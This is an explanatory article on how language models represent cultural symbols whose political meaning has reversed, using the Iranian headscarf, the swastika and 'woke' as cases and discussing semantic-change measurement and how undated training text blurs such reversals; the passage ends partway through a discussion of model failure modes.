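# How language models handle cultural symbols whose political meaning has reversed over time

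## What it means for a symbol's political meaning to reverse

Political symbols are objects, images, garments, practices or words that people use to signal commitment to a cause or group. Sometimes a symbol comes to stand for the side it once opposed, or a harmless sign becomes hostile. These changes matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn what symbols mean from text written before, during and after the change, usually with no date attached. When people ask a model what a flag or garment stands for, or companies use one to help decide whether a post is hateful, an answer that is right for one decade or group of readers can be wrong for another.

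The *political valence* of a symbol is the cause or side that people take it to support, and whether they take it as praise or as hostility. A *reversal* is a change over time after which people widely read the symbol as supporting the side it once opposed, as hostile when it was once benign, or as benign when it was once hostile. Both definitions depend heavily on which people are interpreting the symbol and when, as the headscarf in Iran illustrates.

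### The headscarf in Iran, 1936 to 2026

In December 1935 the government of Reza Shah, the first king of the Pahlavi dynasty, decreed that women must go unveiled. The measure was a decree, though later writers often call it a law or an act. Most urban women then wore the chador, a loose cloth that covers the whole body. On 7 January 1936 the king brought the queen and the princesses, in Western dress, to the graduation ceremony of Tehran's Teacher Training College, where every woman had to appear unveiled. The state later celebrated the date as Women's Liberation Day. *Secular Atmospheres* (Chavoshian, 2019) describes how police and municipal officials went further than the decree, attacking veiled women in the streets and tearing off their chadors. Men and women in Qom and other religious cities protested, especially clerics.

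Women disagreed about the ban. In the University of Arizona's *Unveiling* (2023), a set of teaching extracts, Monique Girgis writes that many professional middle-class women welcomed it because they saw the chador as a mark of backwardness and subjugation. Letters to women's magazines mostly backed the king, though Girgis points out that only literate women wrote them. Many other women, especially older ones, felt that going out unveiled amounted to going out naked, and they stayed at home. The writer Reza Baraheni remembered that his father used to carry first his grandmother and then his mother to the public bath in a sack, and told a policeman who asked that it contained pistachio nuts.

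Reza Shah abdicated in 1941, and his son, Mohammad Reza Shah, left the ban on veiling formally in place but did not enforce it with violence. Motlagh writes in *The Veil in Iran Has Been an Enduring Symbol of Patriarchal Norms* that a covered head in those decades could indicate religious feeling, personal modesty, conservatism or an attachment to tradition. But no veiled woman could hope to rise in the parts of society, politics and business that the court controlled.

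The monarchy's publicity did much to make the veil useful to its opponents by presenting the modern Iranian woman as urban, wealthy and bareheaded. Nematollahi (2026), in *Those Who Tell You What to Wear Today Will Tell You What*, argues that the revolutionary coalition of 1978 and 1979, secular leftists as well as Islamists, accepted this picture but reversed its meaning, so that the veil stood for the struggle against the Shah and the unveiled woman for a rich class in league with foreign powers. A woman could therefore wear a chador to a march in 1978 without holding any particular view about religious dress.

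Time's *The Unfinished Revolution*, a magazine report from the spring of 1979, is valuable because it records several meanings of the chador while they were all current. Women wore it to fulfil a religious duty, to continue protesting against the Shah, and to show support for Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution. For zealots and some liberals, it affirmed a specifically Iranian identity, which the magazine compared to wearing an Afro or a dashiki in America. Many of the 60% of Iranian women who wore a chador at some time considered it simply a garment.

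On 6 March 1979, within weeks of the Shah's fall, Khomeini announced that women could enter government ministries only if they wore the hijab (the Islamic covering, in practice at least a headscarf). Two days later, officials turned away employees who came to work bareheaded. Nematollahi describes how these women marched to Tehran University and interrupted a conference where leftist groups were holding the country's first open celebration of International Women's Day since the 1953 coup. The two crowds merged, and the protests lasted six days. One newspaper reported 15,000 to 20,000 people on a single march. About fifty veiled women walked ahead of it, chanting that "unveiled communists" would never support the workers. National television called the protesters monarchists in the pay of American make-up factories.

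The marchers' clothes did not reliably show their politics. *The Flame of Feminism Is Alive in Iran* (Hakakian, 2019) recounts that veiled women also marched against compulsory veiling and told reporters they objected to losing the choice. Not all the bareheaded women had supported the old regime. A secretary told Time that she had fought because the Shah's government was "greedy and wicked", and that she had not expected to be harassed for going without a scarf. The marchers won a delay. Nematollahi dates the general veiling law to 1982, three years later, though other accounts date it a year earlier or later.

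Once every woman had to cover her head, a covered head revealed very little about her, and people looked for political meaning in how she covered it. Motlagh describes how Iranians came to read the full chador as a sign of affiliation with the Islamic Republic, and a loose headscarf with a knee-length coat as minimal cooperation or even quiet rejection. Azadeh Fatehrad, an artist and scholar who has worked with archives of Iranian feminism, dates a further shift to 1997, after which relaxed and colourful scarves became associated with reform. But she also writes that some women wore the chador to gain access to senior government posts, and that at a university it could mark a student from the provinces, a student from a poor or traditional family, or a rich Tehrani claiming distinction.

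From December 2017, the "Girls of Revolution Street" staged one-person protests in busy parts of Tehran, each taking off a headscarf and waving it. Radio Farda's *Hijabs & Harassment* noted a little over a year later that a few men had done the same. Since men don't have to wear headscarves, their protest can only have been about the rule that women must. Other women in those years turned the compulsory scarf into something attractive, which Fatehrad also treats as resistance.

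On 16 September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after the morality police detained her over how she wore her headscarf. Women burned their scarves in the protests that followed, and the crackdown killed more than 500 people. Many viewers abroad took the burning as a rejection of Islam or a demand to show one's hair. In *Hijab in Iran* (Al Talei, Bazoobandi and Khorrami, 2022), Sara Bazoobandi argues that the women were rejecting the state's control over a private choice, and not necessarily the faith. Motlagh sees the protesters as opposing a long line of rulers, including the Pahlavi kings, who had used women's bodies to display a political programme. On that account, the women of 2022 sided with neither Reza Shah's police nor the morality police, although a photograph of a bareheaded woman in Tehran could have illustrated an official newspaper in 1936 and an opposition one in 2022.

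The hijab's political meaning in Iran is harder to read in 2026 than at any earlier date. Article 638 of the penal code still makes it a crime to appear in public without Islamic hijab, but the Supreme National Security Council halted a much tougher law that parliament had approved in 2024. Kaviani reported in June, in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, that the patrols have largely vanished from the streets and that uncovered hair is common, though unevenly so. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, unveiled women often appeared at pro-government gatherings and in state media. CP24's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026) describes one who carried the national flag and said she was proud of her husband, a soldier. ARY News' *As some hijabs come off in Iran, restrictions still in place* (2026) reports that state television shows such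 women only as long as they support the Islamic Republic.

Hard-liners reject this interpretation of going without a headscarf. At a rally in Isfahan in August, someone carried a placard quoting Israel's prime minister as calling unveiled women his unpaid soldiers, though there is no record of him saying this. Yet The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) reports that a few women without headscarves attend even the hard-liners' nightly rallies. Leading politicians are avoiding a clampdown because they fear wartime unrest.

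Women who have stopped covering their hair disagree about what the change means. A housewife in Isfahan told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by ARY News, that going uncovered had been "only a dream" three years earlier. A painter in Tehran saw no sign of change in the government, and a café owner who had paid fines and bribes was angry that anyone called it freedom. Officials also have other reasons to worry about the cafés, which a newspaper affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards has described as gathering places for protesters, according to the German broadcaster DW. The lull in enforcement may not last. Iran International's *Iran arrests several in hijab crackdown on popular Tehran street* (2026) reports that in November the judiciary announced the arrest of several people whom it accused of encouraging women to defy the rules on the street.

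A symbol's political meaning depends on at least four things: the symbol itself, the group interpreting it, the place and the date. Sentences such as "the headscarf stands for oppression" and "the headscarf stands for resistance" leave out the last three, which largely determine whether they are true. How the symbol is used often matters too, since a chador, a loose scarf and a scarf on the end of a stick are different signals.

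### Four patterns of change

Symbols arrive at conflicting meanings by several routes, and the routes differ in what happens to the older meaning.

*Appropriation* occurs when one group takes over a symbol that others already use, and its use becomes the dominant one. The swastika is the standard case. Jamie Hodgkins, an archaeologist, summarizes its history in *Why Symbols Aren't Forever* (Nautilus, 2019). In the late 1800s, Heinrich Schliemann found more than a thousand variants of the hooked cross at a site he identified as Troy, and his fame carried it into Western popular culture as a sign of well-being. Coca-Cola put it on products, and the Boston Braves wore it on their baseball caps for luck in 1914. Meanwhile, German nationalists took its presence at ancient sites as evidence of an "Aryan race", and Hitler made it the emblem of the Nazi party. Few people in Europe or America have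 since been able to use it innocently. The reversal was not universal, however, because Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, who number a billion or more, have continued to use it as a sacred and auspicious sign.

The headscarf in Iran illustrates *a change in who holds power*. Between 1978 and the mid-1980s, the same movement that had adopted it in opposition to the government took power and made it compulsory, so a sign of dissent became a sign of compliance.

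*Reclamation* happens when people take a hostile word or emblem that was used against them and adopt it as a mark of pride. The Nazis made men imprisoned in concentration camps for homosexuality wear a pink triangle. Gay activists took up the triangle in the 1970s, first as a memorial and a protest, and in the 1980s AIDS campaigners in New York turned it point upwards and printed it above the slogan "Silence = Death". The word "queer" likewise went from an insult to a self-description and then to the title of an academic field, though some older gay people still hear the insult in it.

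A symbol has *coexisting meanings* when an older and a newer meaning, or two rival ones, are in use at the same time. Hodgkins gives the example of Confederate flags and statues in the United States. Many Americans associate them with slavery and white supremacy and want them removed, while others defend them as markers of history and Southern pride. The Odal rune and the kolovrat are also examples. Neo-Nazis display these old European signs, and so do people interested in pre-Christian heritage.

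The swastika reversed in the West in the strict sense defined earlier, because a benign sign became hostile for nearly everybody. The pink triangle also reversed, from hostile to benign. "Queer" has reversed among those who have adopted it, but the change is unfinished elsewhere. "Woke" has also partly reversed, since it was once a term of approval among Black Americans and many speakers now use it mockingly.

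Whether the headscarf's political meaning reversed in Iran depends on which conflict one considers. Asked whether a woman's chador placed her for or against the government, a typical observer would have answered "against" in 1978 and "for" in 1988, which is a strict reversal. Asked whether it placed her with Khomeini's followers or their secular rivals, the observer would have changed answers much less, since the chador already counted as support for Khomeini in 1979. It seems reasonable to call the case a reversal, provided one adds that it concerns the relation to the state.

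Coexisting meanings are those a symbol holds at the same time, and they can arise without a reversal. But they often result from a reversal that stopped partway, and most of the awkward cases are of this kind. Interpreting a reversed symbol takes different information from interpreting one with coexisting meanings. For a swastika on an American building, an observer mainly needs to know the building's date. For a Confederate flag on a truck, the observer needs to know who is flying it and who is looking at it. For a headscarf in Tehran in 2026, the observer would want to know the date, the wearer and the audience, and would probably still be unsure.

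### How a language model comes to hold a meaning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token may be a word or part of one. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text, and repeating. Given the words "In Tehran she wore the veil as a sign of", a model might assign some probability to each of "faith", "protest", "loyalty" and "respect". Those probabilities are the closest thing it has at that point to an opinion about what the veil means. They depend on the preceding words, so adding "in 1978" should lead a good model to raise the probability of "protest".

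The proportions originally come from *pretraining*, in which developers run the model over a very large collection of text, including web pages, books, newspapers and forum posts. At each position the model predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and the associations of symbols, all through this same process. Most documents have no reliable label for when or where they were written. Some mention a date, and a model can learn to use such clues, but the basic procedure doesn't require it to keep a text from 1979 apart from one from 2022.

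A pretrained model mostly just continues text. *Post-training* is the set of later stages that turn it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. Developers usually begin with example conversations and then collect *preference data*, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and records which is better. A training procedure uses many of these choices to estimate what raters like, then adjusts the model to produce more of it. The raters are often people, and sometimes other models following written guidelines.

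When a rater chooses between two answers about a symbol, it may matter a great deal where and when they choose, though it hardly matters for most questions, such as how to sort a list. For example, one answer might call the headscarf a tool of oppression and the other a personal religious choice, views that come from different places and times. An Iranian who had just watched the protests of 2022 and a Muslim student in London might choose differently, each with good reason. The training record typically contains only the question, the two answers and the choice, not where or when the rater made it.

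A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training text ends. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2022 has no information about Mahsa Amini's death or the burning of headscarves. One with a cutoff at the end of 2025 would have information about both, but not about the bareheaded women at pro-government rallies in wartime, and might confidently mistake a photograph of one of them for a picture of a dissident. Many assistants can now search the web for newer pages before answering. This helps when the model detects that its information may be out of date, but it does not change the associations learned in training, which still affect how the model interprets the results.

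The empirical question is how language models handle symbols whose meaning has reversed, and whether they can recover an earlier meaning when asked. There is also a design question about how a model should answer when a user asks what such a symbol means without giving a date, place or group. Better measurements alone will not settle that second question.

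## What dated text shows about changing meanings

Judging whether a model gets an earlier meaning right requires evidence of that meaning from the period itself. For words, that evidence can come from dated text such as newspapers, parliamentary newsletters and forum posts. Researchers have developed ways to compare how people used a word in different periods.

### Measuring a word by its company

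The methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea from linguistics that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A program reads all the text from one period and gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes which other words appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers train the program separately on each period's text, so every word has one vector per period. The directions are arbitrary in each training run, so researchers rotate one period's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible before comparing them.

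The usual measure of change is *cosine distance*. For two vectors a and b it is 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|), where a·b is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

An invented word can illustrate the calculation, using counts of just three words that appear near it. In a sample from the 2000s, "justice" appears near it four times, "aware" three times and "mob" never. In a sample of the same size from the 2020s, the counts are zero, three and four. The vectors are (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5, and the sum of products is 9, so the cosine is 9/25 and the distance, which is one minus the cosine, is 0.64. Real vectors typically have 50 to 300 entries, which the program learns instead of counting directly, but the distance formula is the same.

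Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, call this the global measure, which earlier researchers had already used. They introduce a second, local measure based only on a word's nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors are most similar to its own. They combine the word's 25 nearest neighbours from each period into one list. For each period, they record how similar the word is to everything on that list, then take the cosine distance between the two sets of similarities.

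Suppose the invented word's two nearest neighbours were "alert" and "informed" in the 2000s, and "preachy" and "informed" in the 2020s. If its similarities to "alert", "informed" and "preachy" changed from (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.8), the local distance would be about 0.49. If its neighbours had moved with it and all three similarities had stayed the same, the local distance would be zero, but the global distance could still be 0.64.

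Hamilton and colleagues applied both measures to English, French and German text from 1800 onwards. The local measure consistently showed relatively more change in nouns, which they treat as a rough proxy for cultural change, and the global measure showed more in verbs, where gradual linguistic drift is more common. Between the 1850s and the 1990s, "gay", "virus" and "cell" changed more on the local measure, while "actually", "must" and "promise" changed more on the global one. These six hand-picked English words illustrate the difference more than they test it. Still, political words are much more like "gay" than "must", which is a reason to look at their neighbours as well as how far they have moved.

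Neither measure shows whether a word's meaning has become more positive or more negative. Linguists call a turn for the worse *pejoration* and a turn for the better *amelioration*. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) gives "awful", which meant "full of awe" in the 1850s, as an example of pejoration, and its relative "awesome" as an example of amelioration. One way to detect tone is to check whether a word's vector lies nearer to those of positive or negative words. *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* applied this method to 27 million articles that 47 American news outlets published between 1975 and 2019. Both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets tended to associate positive words with their own side.

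In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) measure changes in meaning in more detail. They use BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and convert its vectors into scores on 65 features, such as "Pleasant" and "Harm", that people had already rated for 535 common words. "Terrific" scored higher on "Pleasant" and "Happy" in the 2000s than in the 1910s, and lower on "Harm" and "Fearful". The method works well for a word whose tone changed for everybody, but for a political word one also has to know who is speaking.

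### How "woke" became an insult

Bleich, AlZubaidy and colleagues (2025), in *The politics of language*, use "woke" to develop the concept of politicized pejoration, in which ideological actors strategically change the meaning of an existing word to undermine their opponents. They tracked the word in mainstream American media, on Twitter and in Google searches from 2010 through 2022, combining statistical analysis of text with close reading of news stories. In their account, Black Americans had used the word to encourage one another to stay aware of racial and social injustice, and the political right turned it into a label for what it saw as the left's hypersensitivity and oppressive tendencies.

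Most accounts date the turn in the meaning of "woke" to around 2020. In *Ideological conflict and lexical change*, Kramar and Ilchenko (2026) searched a large collection of online news from 2010 to 2025 and describe the word as growing more pejorative since 2020, often appearing with "mob". Its use peaked in 2022 and rose again in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office and proclaimed a "war on woke". Prospect's *How “woke” became a four-letter word* (2021) also dates the change to 2020, but points to signs of it in October 2019, when Barack Obama used the word while criticizing young people for calling others out.

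American newspapers suggest an earlier date for when "woke" became pejorative. Bleich's *Politically Correct and Woke*, a separate analysis of four national papers from 1981 through 2020, finds no political use of the word until 2015, and its use was already largely pejorative as it became more common from 2016. This probably reflects what the papers chose to cover. They had also largely ignored "politically correct" while progressives were using it approvingly, and took it up once it became controversial. Schroeter (2025), in *Political correctness gone woke in polarised society*, traces the approving use of "woke" back to 1938 and notes how widely the hashtag #StayWoke circulated after the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri. Someone who had only the four newspapers would miss this reversal and conclude that "woke" had been an insult almost from the start.

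The evidence about who drove the change is more consistent. *The Conservative Hijacking of the Term ‘Woke’ on US Social Media* (2024), notes on a conference talk by Sarah Holland Levin, covers some 18 million tweets and 59,000 YouTube videos from 2012 to 2022. Conservatives steadily increased their use of the word over those years. Liberal and Black commentators may have unintentionally helped this change by engaging with right-wing posts to criticize them. *From social awareness to authoritarian other* (McCurdy, Clarke and Cammaerts, 2025) also attributes the word's redefinition in the Canadian House of Commons between 2019 and 2023 to conservatives.

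The older meaning of "woke" has survived, however. In *I don't care what anyone says*, a newspaper column from August, Armstrong (2026) defends being woke as a good thing. The word therefore has coexisting meanings, and the disagreement between them may not show in the neighbouring words.

Schroeter collected 2,587 articles containing the word "woke" from two left-liberal and three conservative British newspapers, published between October 2021 and October 2022. The words that typically appeared beside "woke" hardly differed between the two groups. She had to read the passages themselves to find that the conservative papers derided it while the left-liberal ones distanced themselves from the derision. VanDreew, Phillips and colleagues found something similar in *What's woke?*, a survey experiment that asked Americans which of two lists of attributes, identities and policies was more woke.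 Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed. If people share an idea of what the word covers but differ over whether to approve of it, comparing neighbouring words could make the two camps look similar and miss the difference in political valence.

### Words that split between camps

A word's meaning can change for everyone, as it did with "awful", or two camps can come to use the word differently at the same time. A model that represents each word with a single vector per period cannot distinguish these cases.

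The invented word from earlier could also split in the 2020s, with one camp still using it in the old way, (4, 3, 0), and the other using it in the new way, (0, 3, 4). If both camps write equally often, their pooled counts are (4, 6, 4), only 0.18 from the old vector, which looks like a mild change. If the second camp writes nine times as much, the pooled counts become (4, 30, 36) and the distance from the old vector rises to 0.55, which looks like a major change. In both cases the two camps are 0.64 apart and the first has not changed its usage. To detect a split, researchers have to separate the camps before measuring.

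Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026), in *When Words Divide*, compared how the left and right used political words in nearly five million posts and comments from Reddit, a discussion site organized into separate forums. They took r/democrats and r/liberal to represent the left and r/conservative and r/republican the right, and divided the years 2008 to 2023 into 11 periods. They then chose 850 politically associated words and labeled each occurrence by side, so that "patriot" became two words, one for each side. For each period, they trained one set of vectors on the combined text, which made the vectors for the two versions comparable without rotation. The cosine distance between these vectors measured how differently the two sides used the word.

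To find trends they used the Mann-Kendall test. It takes every pair of periods, 55 pairs in this case, and counts how often the later period has the larger distance. If rises outnumber falls, or falls outnumber rises, by more than chance would usually produce, the test reports a trend. At the conventional 5% threshold, 119 words grew further apart in meaning between the two sides, 5 grew closer and 566 showed no trend. Another 166 were too rare in some periods to test. (These published counts add up to 856, slightly more than the 850 words on the list.)

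Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Testing 690 words at this threshold would produce roughly 35 false trends, about half in each direction, but the study found 119 trends in one direction and 5 in the other. However, all the words come from the same posts, so a change in the forums as a whole could shift many of them in the same direction. The early data are also limited. The two left-leaning forums contributed fewer than 2,000 posts and comments up to the end of 2011, so the first years had to be combined into one period. Over the whole study, the right-leaning forums supplied about ten times as much text as the left-leaning ones. Yitzchak and colleagues say their results are robust to this imbalance.

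The splits differ from word to word. On the right-leaning forums the nearest neighbours of "radicals" included "marxists", "leftists" and "progressives", while on the left-leaning ones they included "reactionaries", "islamist" and "antigovernment". "Lockdown" was close to "draconian" and "restrictions" on the right, and to "hospitalizations" and "airborne" on the left. The two sides' uses of "poverty" moved apart only a little, from a distance of 0.157 before 2018 to 0.171 afterwards, as the left associated it more with inequality and the right continued to associate it with family structure. These splits don't mean that 119 words changed sides, since both camps presumably still regard poverty as bad, and "radicals" is unflattering on both sides.

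A study of more formal language gives reason for caution about the size of the trend. In *Frankly Speaking*, Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026) examined 10,420 email newsletters that Democratic and Republican members of Congress sent between 2010 and 2025, focusing on 16 words about elections. Two sets of vectors trained on different texts will place even an identically used word some distance apart, so they compared each election word's distance with those of 100 other words of similar frequency. Most of the election words were no further apart than these ordinary words. The main exception was "certification", which rose from the 18th percentile in its first three years to the 72nd in its last three. Yitzchak and colleagues make no such comparison, so some of the divergence they measured may not be specific to politics. The results may also differ because partisan forums diverged more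 than official newsletters did.

The neighbours in the newsletters nevertheless differed sharply, which fits the case for examining them separately. By 2024, Republican uses of "integrity" were close to "eligible citizens" and "citizens vote", while Democratic uses were close to "ethical standards" and "democratic process". Robinette and colleagues conclude that Republicans mean protecting elections from illegitimate ballots and Democrats mean protecting eligible voters' ability to vote. Both parties favour integrity, so the word's meaning has split between them without changing from praise to blame.

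Some of the difference may also come from the topics discussed. Democrats sometimes wrote about integrity in connection with government ethics, and each word has only one vector per party and year, which blends all its uses. "Stolen" is a clearer example. Before 2021 the newsletters applied it to passports, social security numbers and identities, and afterwards to elections. The words around it changed greatly, but it still meant "taken unlawfully".

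### Garments, images and people who don't publish

All these studies measure words. Emoji are a partial exception because people type them into sentences, and *Evolving linguistic divergence* (2023) compared how Americans of different political leanings used both words and emoji in 1.5 million Twitter posts. A flag on a porch or a headscarf on a Tehran street leaves no text to measure. Researchers can measure which words appear near "chador" in dated newspapers, but that would mainly show how journalists interpreted the garment. It would not capture what the chador meant to a woman who wore one to a march in 1978 and wrote nothing about it.

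The people who do write are also unusual. Reddit's political forums attract the politically engaged, and congressional newsletters contain the language of politicians and their staff. Their usage can differ enough from the general public's to affect whether a word seems to have reversed. The Oxford English Dictionary now marks "woke" as "often derogatory", in line with its use in much of the press. Yet when UMass Amherst's *When did 'Woke' Become a Four-Letter Word?* reported a poll of some 1,100 Americans, most still thought "aware" described the word best, although others offered "stupid" and "racist". Researchers can no longer run such a poll for the reversals of the 1930s or the 1970s, so they have to infer what most people meant by a symbol from the writing of a few.

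## Why training on undated text blurs a reversal

The researchers who traced "woke" could sort their newspapers and posts by date before counting. Pretraining text usually isn't sorted this way, and a short calculation shows what a model should then learn about a symbol whose meaning has reversed.

### An average over periods

Let s be the symbol, c the context (the surrounding words, including any question from a user), t a period and v a valence, such as "defiance of the state". A model that predicts its training text well should follow this formula, which adds up one product for each period t:

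P(v | s, c) = Σₜ P(t | s, c) × P(v | s, t, c)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the text treats the symbol as having valence v. P(t | s, c) is the probability that a passage with this symbol and context comes from period t, which depends on how much text each period supplied and on any clues in the context. P(v | s, t, c) is the share of such passages from period t that give the symbol valence v. The left side is the average of these shares across periods, with more weight on the likelier periods.

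Statisticians call this a mixture. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the general form to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples. In that account, the model's prediction averages over hidden "concepts" that could have produced the document, and the examples shift the weight towards the concept that fits. Here the period takes the place of the concept. The formula is arithmetic when applied to the text itself, but applying it to a model assumes, as Xie and colleagues also do, that the model matches the text.

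In a hypothetical set of 10,000 passages about a garment, 1,000 come from a period in which 90% of passages treat it as defiance of the state, and 9,000 come from a later period in which 10% do. Without a clue to the date, the probability that a passage treats the garment as defiance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which matches neither period. Half of the passages that treat it as defiance come from the later period, because that period produced nine times as much text.

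If the context includes a clue, such as the name of a long-closed newspaper, that makes the early period 80% likely, the probability of defiance rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. To raise the odds of the early period from 1 to 9 to 4 to 1, the clue must be 36 times as common in early passages as in later ones. A phrase only three times as common would raise the probability of defiance to just 30%.

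The wording of an undated text offers clues to when it was written. Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2022), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, trained a model to estimate a sentence's date from these clues. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of three web collections. The models predicted text from nearby years better than text from distant ones, so the text must differ from year to year. A question such as "What does this garment stand for?" contains almost no clues to its date.

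### Whether models follow the proportions

Two experiments from 2026 support the assumption that a model's output follows the proportions in its training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent rule and made up half the text, the models gave the correct solution close to half the probability. The models ranked the incorrect solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when these incorrect solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

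Random errors did somewhat worse against the correct solution, at least in the larger models. But a symbol's earlier and later meanings are each fairly consistent within their period, so a reversal resembles the single rule more than random errors. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and were tested on mathematics rather than politics, so the experiment tests the mechanism but provides little evidence of how strongly it affects a current chatbot.

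The other experiment, on verb tense, is from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the most likely next verb was in the past tense. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely is the model's implicit present. For one family of models, they could also count years and tenses in the training text, and these simple counts closely matched the models' predictions. When the developers switched to a second mix of text partway through pretraining, the implicit present moved forward by two years.

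If a model's output follows the proportions in its training text, the period that supplied more text matters. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a million web addresses from one large collection and estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. The estimate uses the date the Internet Archive first recorded each page, so a 1936 newspaper article that a library put online in 2012 would count as recent. Still, writing from the 1930s or the 1970s is probably a small minority of the collection.

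A symbol's most recent meaning can also be the less common one in the training data. *Dated Data* (2024) found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in another training collection were versions from before 2023, even though it also included a newer copy of Wikipedia. A model trained soon after a reversal may therefore learn from far more text with the old meaning than with the new one.

### Change over time or disagreement between camps

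Suppose a collection contains 10,000 undated passages about an invented garment, half treating it as defiance and half as loyalty. The meaning may have reversed, with 5,000 passages coming from an early period when everyone saw defiance and 5,000 from a later one when everyone saw loyalty. Or all 10,000 may come from a single year in which two equally large camps disagreed. If the passages differ in no other way, both histories produce the same text, and training on it produces the same model. But the right answer to "What did the garment mean in the early period?" is "defiance" if the meaning reversed, and depends on whom you ask if it never changed.

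This is an identification problem, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data even when the data is completely known, so collecting more undated text of the same kind doesn't help.

Real passages do differ in other ways, which helps up to a point. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) show in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that when data come from a known number of hidden groups, an analyst can generally recover the groups' sizes and characteristics from at least three features that vary independently within each group. If the "defiance" passages also used older spellings and mentioned different politicians, an analyst might separate them from the rest. But the groups come without labels, so the analyst needs outside information to tell whether they are periods, parties or regions. This could be dates on some of the passages or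 a reference to a known event, and some researchers supply it by adding dates to the training text.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes a question about how central the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. A colonial government commission credited Macaulay in 1882, while an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 gave much of the credit to Indians themselves. Without the title pages, a reader could not tell whether opinion had changed over those forty years or a nationalist and a colonial government simply disagreed.

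Underwood and colleagues remark that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do in 2026. P(v | s, t, c) is therefore also an average over the groups writing in that period. For Tehran in 1979, it would cover all the meanings of the chador that Time magazine recorded. Even if every passage were dated, a model would still need information about who wrote it.

Facts present a similar problem. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared facts that change over time and facts that people dispute with facts that have one fixed answer. They found more internal conflict in three language models over the changing and disputed facts, measured partly by how much a model's answers varied in meaning. To tell changing facts from disputed ones, however, they had to use data from outside the models, counting database edits for changing facts and cases where Wikipedia editors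 had undone each other's changes for disputed ones.

### When a text was written and what it describes

So far t has meant the date of writing, but a passage also has a subject date, the time it describes. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) calls these dates the timestamp and the content time, and gives as an example a document published today about the Second World War. *Time*'s report on the chador and Nematollahi's essay both describe Tehran in early 1979, but they were written 47 years apart.

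Research on dated training often merges the time a text was written with the time at which its statements are valid. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) lets t stand for either. This does little harm for a fact such as which team a footballer played for, because later writers mostly agree with contemporaries. But it can matter a great deal for a symbol, because many later writers judge the symbol by what happened next.

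In the first invented example, suppose 3,000 of the 9,000 later passages are memoirs, histories and articles about the early period, and that only 10% of them treat the garment as defiance, like the rest of the later text. Together with the 1,000 passages written at the time, that makes 4,000 about the early period. Defiance appears in 900 of the passages written at the time and 300 of the later ones, or 30% of the total. A model could correctly identify the period every passage is about and still arrive at 30%, even though 90% of the passages written at the time describe defiance. A question such as "What did the garment mean in 1978?" gives the subject date, while asking how newspapers of 1978 described it comes closer to specifying the date of writing.

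Retrospective writing can be accurate. Historians can compare sources that nobody at the time had seen together, and a woman who wrote nothing about her chador in 1978 may have explained it in a memoir decades later. So 30% is a poor estimate of what writers said at the time, but it may be no worse as an account of what the garment meant to its wearers.

### Three failures to look for

The calculation predicts that a model will favour whichever meaning has more text behind it. In the first example, a model that always chose the likelier meaning would never mention defiance, even though it had learned an 18% probability for it. To confirm this failure, researchers would need to show that answers change when developers alter the mix of training text, and that they favour the older meaning wherever older text is more plentiful. Symbols with more old text than new are especially informative,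 because on most others a general preference for recent meanings would produce the same answers.

A date in the question should reduce this failure, but only if the model uses it. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, describe a small model that named Nawaz Sharif when asked who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the model may have favoured a popular answer. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that something similar happens across cultures, with models basing political concepts on the dominant sources. For Wolof speakers in Senegal, for example, *demokaraasi* emphasizes solidarity and collective security, which English-language writing about democracy mostly does not. This argument is based on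 analogy, not on an experiment.

Alternatively, the model might *blend the two meanings*, either switching between them from one answer to the next or merging them into an account that nobody held, for example that the garment always expressed reluctant loyalty. Dhingra and colleagues call the equivalent problem with facts "averaging". They found that a model trained on undated news from 2010 to 2018 did worse than single-year models on facts that had held for less than five years, and better on longer-lasting ones.

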